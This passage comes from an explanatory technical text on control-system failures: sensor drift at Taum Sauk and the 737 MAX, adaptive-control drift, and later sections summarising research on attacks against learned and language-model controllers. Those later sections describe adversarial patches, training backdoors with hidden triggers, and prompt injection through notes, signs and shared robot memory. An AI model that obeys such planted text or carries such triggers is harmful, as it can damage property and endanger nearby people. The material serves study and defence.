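With a = 0.9 and B = 0.1, a gain of 1 passes on half of the sensor's error and a gain of 9 passes on 90%. Integral control passes on all of it. For the tank, a = 1, so even the simple rule passes on the whole error.

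At 1.3 m, the water is still below the rim, but the safety margin is smaller. If the pump sticks at full power, the water reaches the rim in 350 seconds instead of 500. A high-level alarm set at 1.9 m on the same gauge would never sound, because the gauge reads only 1.7 m when the tank is full.

Feedback handles a worn pump much better. If the pump delivers only half the flow the controller commands, integral control doubles the command and the level stays at 1.0 m. The wear remains hidden until the pump reaches its limit, which has fallen from 0.03 to 0.015 m³/s. When the evening demand rises to 0.016 m³/s, the level starts to fall, and the tank would run dry in just under three hours.

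### Taum Sauk, 2005

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water into a hilltop reservoir and later letting it run back down through turbines. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir. The overflow washed out part of the rock embankment, and all the water escaped within 25 minutes. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) explains how the level sensors became inaccurate.

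The sensors measured water pressure, which depends on the depth of water above them. They sat in a plastic pipe that ran down the inner slope of the dam. When the fasteners holding the pipe failed, it bowed sideways and lifted the sensors. A sensor that rises by a metre has a metre less water above it, so it reads the water level as a metre too low.

The owner, AmerenUE, knew something was wrong. On 25 September, waves washed over the wall when the still water was about 12 cm below the top. Two days later, staff estimated that the sensors were off by about 12 cm and added that amount to the readings in software. In early October they found the bowed pipe and lowered by about 60 cm the reading at which the last pump would stop. Engineers designed a stiffer mounting but did not plan to install it until the following spring.

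Both corrections treated the error as constant, but the pipe kept moving. By the morning of the breach, the sensors were reading about 1.2 m low. The figures below are converted from FERC's elevations.

| Level on 14 December | Compared with the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Estimated peak of the water | 22 cm above |
| Upper backup probe | 20 cm above |
| Lower backup probe | 12 cm above |
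| Reading at which the last pump would stop | 91 cm below |
| Reading of the main sensors at the peak | 100 cm below |

The unsafe control action was a pumping command that lasted too long. At the peak, the displayed level was still about 9 cm short of the point at which the controller would stop the last pump.

Several cross-checks could have caught the error. The software could compare the three main sensors with one another. Staff had removed one from the average because it disagreed with the other two. But all three were in the same pipe, so the remaining two rose together and continued to agree.

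The two backup probes were meant to stop the pumps when water touched them. Staff had raised the probes to avoid false trips, and they ended up higher than the lowest part of the wall. That part had sunk by about 60 cm since construction, so the plant had drifted as well as the sensor. The controller also required both probes to stay wet for 60 seconds, a condition it never registered. FERC calculated that at least 9 cm less water would have gone over the wall if either probe could have stopped the pumps after ten seconds, although the reservoir would still have overflowed.

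A check on how fast the displayed water level was rising might have given hours of warning. Late on 13 December, with both pumps running, the displayed level rose 30 cm in 20 minutes, when FERC estimated it should have risen about 76 cm. The software recorded the figures but had no alarm for an implausible rate.

The flood peaked at about 7,700 m³/s. It destroyed the home of a state park's superintendent, damaged the park and caught motorists on a nearby road. It injured five people, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials.

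### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

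On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20° higher than its right. A workshop had miscalibrated the left sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed. *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) gives the error as 21°.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the flight. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, pushing the nose down. The pilots reversed the movement with switches on their control wheels, which reset MCAS, and about five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. The cycle later repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

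Pushing the nose down should have lowered the measured angle of attack and switched MCAS off. With the sensor reading 20° too high, the measured angle would fall below the threshold only when the true angle was more than 20° below it. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, also found that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. Repeated commands could therefore add up, much as integral control accumulates a constant error, until the pilots could no longer counter them with the elevator, the control surface they move directly.

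On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, 59° above the right one. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and all 157 people on board died. The sensor failed suddenly rather than drifting. The US NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, while Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault. According to AeroInside, the Ethiopian report also names MCAS's repeated response to the false angle as a probable cause of the crash.

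On both flights the other sensor gave a very different angle, so comparing the two would have exposed the fault. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. According to the Indonesian investigators' findings, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the missing warning also made it harder for mechanics to find the bad sensor after an earlier flight.

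Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command, but it moved the stabiliser directly in the simulator instead of feeding in a false sensor reading. The NTSB says these tests omitted the other effects of a bad sensor, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots on both flights had to deal with all of these effects at once.

The revised software uses both sensors. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle is high, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to counter it. The FAA also required a test of each sensor before an aircraft returned to service, and the sensor's repair manual now includes a final independent check. With only two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but can't always determine which is right, so it needs a safe response. MCAS does nothing when the sensors disagree.

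### Controllers that adjust themselves

The controllers described so far had fixed settings. Since the 1950s, engineers have also built adaptive controllers, which change their own gains while the plant runs. A learned controller that keeps updating itself does the same thing with many more parameters, so failures of adaptive control are a good guide to how it can fail.

Suppose an engineer doesn't know how strongly the tank's controller should respond, and lets it find out:

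u[k] = −K[k] y[k]

K[k+1] = K[k] + y[k]²

When the level is far from the setpoint, K rises quickly and the controller responds more strongly. As the level nears the setpoint, y approaches zero and K stops rising. This works well with a perfect gauge.

A real gauge has noise. If its readings vary by about 1 cm around the true level, y² averages 0.0001 even when the water is exactly at the setpoint. Because y² is never negative, K can only go up. Starting from 0.05, it passes 1 after about two and a half hours. At that gain, a reading 1 cm too high stops the pump and one 1 cm too low doubles its flow, so the pump constantly changes speed. The level hardly moves, and an operator watching it would conclude that the controller was doing well.

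This is called parameter drift. The adaptation rule treats noise as a control error, and nothing pulls the gain back.

A controller that estimates the plant's behaviour can also drift when the plant is steady, because measurement noise can then be larger than the changes it learns from. Suppose it estimates a pump's effect by dividing the change in a tank's water level by the extra flow. An extra 0.01 m³/s for a minute raises the water by 6 cm, so 1 cm of noise changes the estimate by a sixth. Once the level is steady, the extra flow may be only 0.0001 m³/s, which raises the water by 0.6 mm in a minute. The same 1 cm of noise can then make the pump seem almost 18 times as strong as it is or, in the other direction, make it seem to drain the tank.

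A controller that succeeds can lose the information it needs to keep its settings right. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) studied this on a flexible beam fixed at one end. The controller learned to cancel a steady vibration. When it kept adapting afterwards, its parameters gradually drifted and the vibration control got worse, both in simulation and on the real beam. The beam is a simple laboratory plant, but its controller deteriorated without an attack or any change to the beam.

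### The Rohrs counterexample

By around 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, provided the plant matched the form assumed in the proof. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and his co-authors showed that small departures from that form could make the controllers unstable.

Their example is a plant that behaves almost like a simple lag, moving gradually towards a new value after each command. If the plant were exactly a simple lag, any positive feedback gain would give a stable loop. The real plant also has faster dynamics that the designer left out of the model. These barely affect slow movements but delay the response to fast ones.

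When the output swings at about two and a half cycles a second, the delay amounts to half a cycle. A correction meant to push the output down arrives when the output is already on its way down, and adds to the swing. At a low gain this does no lasting harm, because each swing is smaller than the one before, but at a gain above about 17 each swing is larger.

A small, steady ripple at that frequency is enough to push the gain past the limit. The controller can't remove the ripple, so the error never disappears, and the adaptation rule keeps raising the gain. The output looks acceptable until the gain passes the limit and the oscillation grows.

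The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the model matched the plant exactly, which no model of a real plant does. Later work restored guarantees by limiting how far the parameters could move. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates such limits for a class of simple plants and shows that they keep Rohrs's example bounded.

### The X-15, 1967

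The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. The controller raised its gains as far as it could and lowered them when it detected the small oscillation that appears near the stability limit. High gains suited thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect. As the aircraft descended into thicker air, the same surface movement had a much greater effect, so the gains had to come down.

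On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams lost control of an X-15 at 230,000 feet (70 km) and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. Adams reported a spin, and 29 seconds later the aircraft came out of it upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 flight control system went into a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26° a second, the fastest they could move. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

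The oscillation took away the controls when a recovery might have been possible, though it came after the spin and so did not cause the initial loss of control. An actuator already moving at full speed falls behind its commands, which adds delay to the loop, much like the missing dynamics in Rohrs's example. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* records that engineers had met problems with actuator speed limits and structural resonance while developing the system.

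*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA review, calls this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a craft with an adaptive flight control system. That is reassuring, though few crewed aircraft have had such systems. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the controller's behaviour in a detailed simulation and used the lessons to design a replacement whose proof of stability depends on assumptions about the aircraft.

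### What the repairs cost

Engineers have several standard ways to stop parameter drift. Each one gives up some of the benefit of adapting.

A dead zone switches off adaptation when the error is small. If the tank's controller ignores errors below 3 cm, three times the usual noise, the gain takes about three and a half days to pass 1 instead of two and a half hours. The gain still drifts because noise occasionally exceeds 3 cm. A wider zone would slow the drift further but would also stop the controller from learning from real errors inside the zone. Dead zones can work well in practice. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) tested three versions on a quadcopter. They reduced the rapid oscillations caused by drift without much effect on how well the drone followed its path, and the simplest version worked best.

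Leakage continually pulls each parameter back towards a chosen value, often zero. For the tank, the rule becomes

K[k+1] = (1 − λ) K[k] + y[k]²

With λ = 0.001, the upward push from noise and the downward pull balance at K = 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, which is a safe gain. But this value depends on the gauge's noise, not on what the tank needs. A gauge with a fifth of the noise would lower K to 0.004. The controller would then respond weakly to the next change in demand until the error grew enough to raise the gain again. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies the same weaknesses in general: the response to disturbances can be poor, and the guaranteed final error depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer can't calculate it beforehand.

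Projection sets a hard limit on the parameters. With a limit of 0.5, a K that is drifting upward stops at 0.5 and stays there. This is the most direct protection, but someone has to choose the limit. If it is too low, the controller can't adapt to a real change in the plant, and if it is too high, the loop may become unstable before the parameter reaches it. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection stopped drift in experiments but that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the limit.

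Paredes Salazar and Goel instead stop the adaptation once the controller has performed well for some time. They track a running average of the squared vibration z:

average[k] = γ × average[k−1] + (1 − γ) × z[k−1]²

The parameters freeze while the square root of this average is below a threshold. With a dead zone, learning could stop too early when the vibration passes through zero. The average prevents this because, with γ = 0.99, it covers roughly the last 100 readings. The method kept the parameters bounded and still controlled the beam's vibration. The threshold must suit the plant, and the method depends on the sensor that measures performance. If that sensor stops responding, the average falls and the controller freezes its parameters when they may most need to change.

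### When a learned controller no longer fits

The parameters of many learned controllers stay fixed after installation, but the conditions around them can change. CISA and its Australian partner agency, ASD's ACSC, list the resulting "model drift" among the known risks of AI in industrial plants. They attribute it to new data unlike the training data and to changes in the production process.

Suppose a learned model forecasts the town's demand and the pump supplies that amount. In its training data, demand stayed near 10 litres a second. During a heatwave, the town draws 16 and the model still forecasts 10. If nothing corrected the pump, the tank would empty in 28 minutes. If the simple rule with K = 0.05 ran underneath and adjusted the flow, the level would settle only 12 cm low. This is a good reason to keep a conventional loop below a learned model, as long as the gauge is accurate.

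Such errors are more serious in a physical system than in a model that only produces text. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that physical dynamics can amplify a mistake before anything corrects it, and that a chance reflection can cause the same failure in a robot's laser sensor as an attacker's laser pulse.

A change in the plant can destabilise a controller that was tuned for speed. Suppose a learned controller corrects 120% of the error at each step. The error changes sign and shrinks to a fifth of its size, so the loop settles quickly. If maintenance staff then fit an actuator twice as strong, the controller corrects 240% of the error. Each error is now 1.4 times the size of the last, so the loop is unstable. A controller that had corrected 50% at each step would have stayed stable with the new actuator.

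Gao and colleagues observe that a robot's task, surroundings and body can all change together, which makes it hard to tell what needs adapting. For example, if technicians replace a worn gripper and the lighting on the same day, it could be difficult to trace the cause of a rise in dropped parts.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but the controller itself has shaped that data. Suppose engineers refit the tank's equation, x[k+1] = A x[k] + B u[k], to a month of normal operation. The controller always used u = −0.05x, so every record follows

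x[k+1] = (A − 0.05B) x[k] = 0.995 x[k]

The data determine only the combination A − 0.05B. The true values, A = 1 and B = 0.1, fit perfectly, but so do A = 0.995 and B = 0, which describe a pump with no effect, and A = 0.985 and B = −0.2, which describe a pump that drains the tank. An engineer who used that last model to get a faster response would choose a negative gain, which floods the real tank. More data would not help while the gain and setpoint stay the same.

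Well-controlled plants also produce few records of trouble. If a tank's level has stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 m all month, a model trained only on that month has no examples of the tank nearly full. Retraining can also build in a sensor error. If the gauge has been reading 0.3 m low, the records still show a steady 1.0 m. A monitor trained on them would treat the faulty readings as normal and raise an alarm when someone installed an accurate gauge.

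Engineers can address these problems by keeping older data that covers unusual conditions and by varying the setpoint slightly during normal operation, so that the records show how the pump responds. Varying the setpoint reduces performance somewhat. Gao and colleagues also require validation of new parameters before anyone puts them on a robot. If the validation data comes only from the period used for retraining, it will contain the same gaps.

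There is little public evidence of how fast deployed learned controllers deteriorate. Yokogawa compares steam use under its ENEOS controller with steam use under manual control, which doesn't show whether the controller got better or worse while it ran. Repeating the same test every month would be more useful.

### Testing for drift

A drift test compares recent data with a reference period. Suppose the demand model's forecasts usually miss by about 1 litre a second in either direction, with an average error of zero. After the town grows, they are 0.5 litres a second too low on average. The operator can learn almost nothing about this shift from one day's error. But the uncertainty in an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so after 36 daily peaks it is 1/6 of a litre a second, a third of the shift.

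The choice of what to test matters more than the test's formula. Under integral control, the gauge shows an average of 1.0 m whether it is accurate or not, so a test on the displayed level can't detect a slipped gauge. In the water tank, the pump's flow doesn't change either, because it still has to match demand. If the tank drained by gravity, its outflow would rise with the square root of the depth, so holding the water at 1.3 m instead of 1.0 m would take about 14% more flow.

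| What has drifted | What the operator sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge reads 0.3 m low | A steady 1.0 m and normal flow | A dipstick or an independent gauge |
| The pump delivers half its flow | A steady 1.0 m, but a doubled command | A flow meter on the pump |
| The controller has raised its own gain | A steady 1.0 m, but a restless pump | A record of the gain over time |
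| The demand model is out of date | A low level at busy times | Forecasts compared with metered demand |

A residual monitor can help with sudden changes, but as the slow ramp showed, it may miss gradual ones. CISA and its partners recommend that plants set limits at which control returns to a system without AI. They also advise training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

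Recalibration means comparing a sensor with a known reference and correcting any error. The right interval depends on how fast the sensor drifts. If a gauge drifts by up to 2 cm a month and the plant can tolerate an error of 10 cm, staff have to check it at least every five months. A fixed interval like this works only if the drift is steady. At Taum Sauk, staff compared the reservoir with a fixed scale once a week, but the sensors shifted noticeably on 2 December and again on 13 December, the day before the breach.

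Calibration can also introduce an error, as it did with the Lion Air sensor, so a second person or a different instrument should check the result.

### Why redundant sensors can drift together

With three gauges, a controller can use the middle reading and ignore one that has failed. This works well if the gauges fail independently, but gauges of the same make and age often don't.

The error of gauge i is c + eᵢ, where c is shared by all the gauges and eᵢ is specific to that gauge. Averaging n gauges divides the typical individual error by √n but leaves c unchanged. Comparing two gauges gives eᵢ − eⱼ, because c cancels. If three gauges all read about 0.3 m low and differ by only a centimetre, they pass every comparison with one another, and the controller holds the water at 1.3 m while the gauges read about 1 m.

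Shared errors have ordinary causes, such as the pipe at Taum Sauk. Gauges in the same water collect the same deposits, and identical parts age at similar rates. A technician who calibrates all three gauges against a faulty reference gives them the same error.

Redundant sensors are more useful when they have less in common. A pressure sensor at the bottom of a water tank and an ultrasonic one above the water respond differently to dirt, temperature and a loose mounting. Staff can also replace gauges at different times so that they can regularly compare the old ones with a new one.

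Different kinds of sensor are harder to compare, however. Taum Sauk had another pressure sensor, on the large pipe between the reservoir and the turbines, and its readings showed the main sensors moving. But this sensor was unreliable while the pumps ran, and the normal difference between its readings and those of the main sensors changed with the water temperature. An automatic comparison would have had to allow for both problems.

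Software estimates of a reading, sometimes called virtual sensors, need the same care. A model trained on the old gauge's readings to predict the tank's level will learn that gauge's error, and running more copies of the model will not correct it.

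## Manipulated inputs to neural and language-model controllers

A controller with accurate sensors and an up-to-date model can still send a harmful command if an attacker manipulates its inputs. The attacker can do this without breaking into the host, for example by putting a patterned object in front of a camera or sending a message that the controller will read.

The method of manipulation depends on the controller. A neural network turns numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into a command, and small changes to many of those numbers can alter the command substantially. A language model also reads text, and it may follow an instruction in a document, on a sign or in another program's output.

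### How small changes shift a network's output

Suppose a camera replaces the tank's gauge, and a network estimates the water level from a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the estimate is a weighted sum in which each pixel raises or lowers the result by 0.004 m per unit of brightness. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the estimate by 0.04 mm. If an attacker changes all 10,000 by 0.01, each in the direction that lowers the estimate, it falls by 0.4 m. The picture looks the same to a person, but the controller receives an estimate of 0.6 m instead of 1.0 m and runs the pump at full power.

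Random noise of the same size as a deliberate change to the input would mostly cancel out and move the estimate by about 4 mm. A network that works well in noisy conditions may therefore still fail against a deliberate change.

Real networks behave much like a weighted sum when the changes to their input are small. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel. An attacker without a copy can use a substitute network, because changes that fool one network often fool others. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this transfer between learned controllers of different designs.

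*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) studies robot controllers that engineers have trained to respect safety limits. At each step k, the attacker adds a small change δ to the observation o:

o′[k] = o[k] + δ[k], with no entry of δ larger than ε

u[k] = π(o′[k])

π is the learned rule that turns observations into commands, and ε limits how much any one reading can change. The attacker prepares the attack using only recordings of the task done safely and has no access to the controller's parameters. The attack alters the observations the controller receives, but the robot's true state still follows the laws of physics. The controller therefore applies any safety limit it has learned to the altered observation. If the camera reads 0.4 m low, a controller trained to keep the water below 1.9 m could let the tank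 overflow while estimating the level at 1.6 m.

### Why errors compound in a loop

Errors can build up in a control loop because each command changes the state from which the next one starts, whereas a network that mislabels one photograph does not affect the next photograph.

How far the errors build up depends on the plant. In the tank, a constant error of 0.4 m raises the water to 1.4 m, where it stays. In a car, the error keeps growing. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and a false view of the lane makes it turn one degree further off course each second. After t seconds it is about 0.17t² metres off to the side. With 0.9 m to spare on each side, it leaves its lane in 2.3 seconds. If the false view lasts only one second, the car is 17 cm off and can steer back.

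*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made lane-centring systems steer cars out of their lane within a driver's reaction time.

A few bad commands can also push the plant into conditions that were rare in a learned controller's training data. The controller's next commands are then likely to be worse, even if the attacker has stopped.

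An attack also does more harm at some moments than at others. A minute of full pumping is harmless when the tank level is 1.0 m but causes an overflow when it is 1.9 m. An attacker who can wait for the right moment therefore needs less influence than one who has to act all the time. *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some camera frames significantly degraded driving in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the car's mistakes affect what it sees next. The paper also presents a detector for such disturbances, but tests it only against attackers who don't know about it.

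Developers can include attacks in a controller's training, but choosing their strength is difficult. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disturbances compound along the controller's path. Disturbances that are too strong make the task impossible, so the controller learns nothing, while weak ones do little to make it robust.

### Attacks that plan ahead

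An attacker who can influence a system repeatedly may do best by first moving it into a more vulnerable state. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026), a preprint from November, treats an attack as a policy, a rule that gives the attacker's best action in each state of the system.

Their example is a self-driving car that is always in one of six states: stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. Each state uses different models and sensors, so some are easier to manipulate than others. If the attacker tries to cause action a in state s, the chance that the car moves to state s′ is

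T(s, a, s′) = α × [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × P(s′ | s)

Here α is the attack's chance of success in that state, and P(s′ | s) is the chance that the car would have gone to s′ anyway. Choi and colleagues reward the attacker for reaching a target state, with a smaller reward the longer it takes. They then use standard methods to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

Suppose an attacker wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane. They could first make it start parking, which works 90% of the time, but stopping it from there works only 20% of the time, so the overall chance is 18%. Making it decelerate first works only 50% of the time, but stopping it from there works 80% of the time, so the overall chance is 40%. Deceleration is the better first step even though it fails more often than parking. Strengthening only the sensors used for lane keeping could therefore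 leave the easier route open.

Choi and colleagues have not tried this theoretical result on a real system. They assume that the attacker knows every state and transition, and that a failed attack does not change the car's behavior. A real attack might instead cause a third action that neither side intended.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) demonstrates a simpler, adaptive attack. A vehicle drives ahead of the victim, shows it patterns on a display, and adjusts them based on the victim's response to lead it along a chosen route. The method worked in the CARLA simulator and on a small physical car. Like the AI agents in PLCBench, the attacker runs its own feedback loop around the victim's control loop.

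### When a fooled component doesn't crash the car

An attack that fools one component may have no effect on the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time could still fail to change what the car did. The rest of the software tracks objects over time, so brief misses may not matter. If a detector misses an object in 70% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten given frames in a row is less than 3%. A printed pattern that stays in view might cause longer runs of misses, so only a test of the full vehicle can show whether an attack changes how it drives.

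Newer systems use one network to turn camera images into a planned path, which removes some of those intermediate steps. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked several of these planners using recorded drives. Direct changes to the digital images caused many kinds of failure, while physical patches mainly caused frontal collisions. In one detailed test, the patches never sent the car off the road or into the wrong lane. For one planner, patches lowered the driving score by at most 3.3%, although digital changes degraded it badly. Results from altered image files are therefore weak evidence of what a poster beside the road can do.

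### Patterned objects and robot arms

Vision-language-action models, which control a robot's movements directly, have done poorly in physical tests of such attacks. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test of a printed patch in the workspace of a real arm controlled by the open model OpenVLA. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. The simple defences the researchers tried did not suppress the attack.

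Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a sphere with a specially designed surface. It cut the average success rate of two other robot models by 31.2% to 39.9%. In complex scenes, their success rate fell to almost nothing. The team tested the sphere in simulation and on real robots.

Any unfamiliar object might confuse a robot, so a good test of adversarial patches needs an ordinary patch for comparison. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) included one. On a simulated benchmark, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one. It failed 79.3% to 86.0% with an adversarial patch designed without access to the model's internals, and 100% with one designed with full access. Much of the increase therefore came from the adversarial design, but the ordinary patch alone raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points.

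In the same study, researchers put a printed patch in view of a real robot arm that was moving a slice of bread to a basket. The arm went to a position the attacker had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

Most of these experiments count failed tasks, not injuries or damage. An arm that stops leaves the bread on the table, but the same stop could be dangerous if the arm were holding something over a person or if another machine were waiting for it to move.

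### Hidden triggers planted in training

Someone who can alter a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. *StepTrigger* (2026), which studies legged robots, notes that such a model can pass standard validation because it behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

The trigger need not look suspicious. *FlowHijack* (2026) used ordinary features of a scene as triggers, such as an open drawer or an upside-down cup, in simulation and on a real arm. *State Backdoor* (2026) used a slight change in the robot's starting position, so there is no added object to notice. In one demonstration, a robot that normally pushed a tennis ball to a target barely moved the ball.

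*AttackVLA* (2025) argues that a backdoor planted through poisoned training can teach a robot a long sequence of new actions chosen by the attacker, whereas a patch can only use movements the model already produces. The paper demonstrates such a backdoor in simulation and on physical robots. The backdoor's trigger combines an object in view with a phrase in the instruction.

Triggers that combine an object with a phrase are hard to find by testing. If each appears independently in one test in 100, they appear together in one test in 10,000, and a thousand tests have less than a 10% chance of including the trigger. Running more tests of the same kind raises that chance slowly. Records of where the training data came from and who could change it may be more useful.

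### Text that a model takes as an order

A PLC's program reads the setpoint from a fixed place in memory, so it can't treat a remark in a maintenance report as a setpoint. A language model receives its rules, the operator's request and the report together as text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow the labels, but the model still has to infer which words are instructions.

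The line planted in the tank's maintenance report could raise the setpoint because the model opens the report as part of its normal work, mistakes the line for a request from the operator, and uses its permission to write the new value.

This is indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in something the model reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker alters the task itself. The attacker can also be the user, who can sometimes persuade a robot's model to accept a dangerous order it would otherwise refuse.

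### Notes and signs in a robot's view

A written note in view of a robot's camera can carry a prompt injection. For *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real bench with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They asked three models to plan how to put a fruit in the blue basket. Each photograph included one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless greeting. The models produced 5,670 plans, but no robot arm carried them out.

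The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused the wrong result. Plain labels on the table didn't work either, but notes presented as authoritative, for example as safety rules, succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stating the full sorting rule in the operator's command made some attacks more successful, apparently because it gave the note a rule to replace.

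Samarakoon and colleagues split each success rate into how often the model's explanation mentioned the note and how often the attack succeeded when it did. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, for an overall success rate of 27%. Gemini mentioned it more often, in 52.1% of trials, but complied in only 56.4% of those. Qwen did both less often. The model's explanation mentioned the note in almost every successful attack, so a monitor that reads explanations could help.

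The team also tested three defences: warning the model to ignore text in the scene, having the same model check the plan in a separate call, and covering all text in the picture before the model received it.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

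Covering the text worked every time, but it would also stop a robot from reading a medicine label. The sample of 5,670 consists of ten near-identical repeats of each of 567 combinations of model, note, layout and command, so it is less varied than its size suggests. All three models are well behind today's best, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) parked one small robotic vehicle in front of another, so the correct command was to stop. Given the rear vehicle's camera images, GPT-4o output a command to proceed 4.28% of the time. That rate rose to 87.76% with a printed sign on the vehicle ahead and 92.50% with the sign beside the route. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17.40% to 54.29% with the sign on the vehicle and 42.14% with it beside the route. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision but cited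 the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

The researchers also simulated a drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof until they put a sign on the other, and then it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. They found these signs through a search, and simpler ones sometimes failed, so the figures don't show how well a passer-by's handwritten sign would work.

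### Injection in a team of robots

When several robots share a language model, text aimed at one can affect the others. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (August 2026), Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi ran 252 trials in a simulated kitchen using GPT-4o-mini and LLaMAR, a system in which central software plans for every robot. The robots had jobs such as putting food in the fridge. The injected text contained instructions to break a mug and an egg or, in some trials, to put a knife in a microwave.

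In 80 trials with a single robot, the results were:

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions, and the job failed | 44 |
| Harmful actions, and the job succeeded | 10 |
| No harmful goal achieved, and the job succeeded | 6 |
| Neither succeeded | 20 |

Even without an attack, the robot finished this job only seven times in ten, so the injections did not cause all the failures. The ten trials in which it did both are especially hard to catch through monitoring, because a check on whether the food reached the fridge would find nothing wrong.

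Longer harmful plans were harder to cause through text in the robot's observations. The robot completed an average of 63% of the two breakages but only 15% of the four steps with the knife. When the same kind of text was in the task description, it completed 57% and 45%, probably because the planning module also read the text and included the later steps in the plan.

With two robots, named Alice and Bob, text in Alice's observations led Bob to take harmful actions in all five trials, but text in Bob's observations never affected Alice. With three robots, text in the first robot's observations affected each of the others in 60% of trials, and text in the last robot's observations affected neither of the others. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt and say that the model had chosen Alice's action before it encountered Bob's text. That explanation is doubtful because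 the model receives both robots' observations before it writes any action. The pattern may still be real, but swapping the robots' order and names would better test its cause.

Giving each robot its own call to the model cut Bob's harmful trials from three in five to none in five. If the change had made no difference, a split that favourable would occur about one time in 12. A test with three robots also found no spread, which makes the result more convincing. But Alice still followed the text in her own observations, and her harmful actions rose from an average of 0.8 to 4.4 because Bob no longer did most of them.

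The separation also left a shared memory unprotected. In all five trials, a message written to fit Bob's job put a false story into that memory. Bob repeated the story in his explanations in four trials, and in one he acted on it after finishing his own work.

The system had no safety filters, and the researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it. Real robots might misread a sign, so the observation results are closer to an upper limit.

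### The calendar invitation

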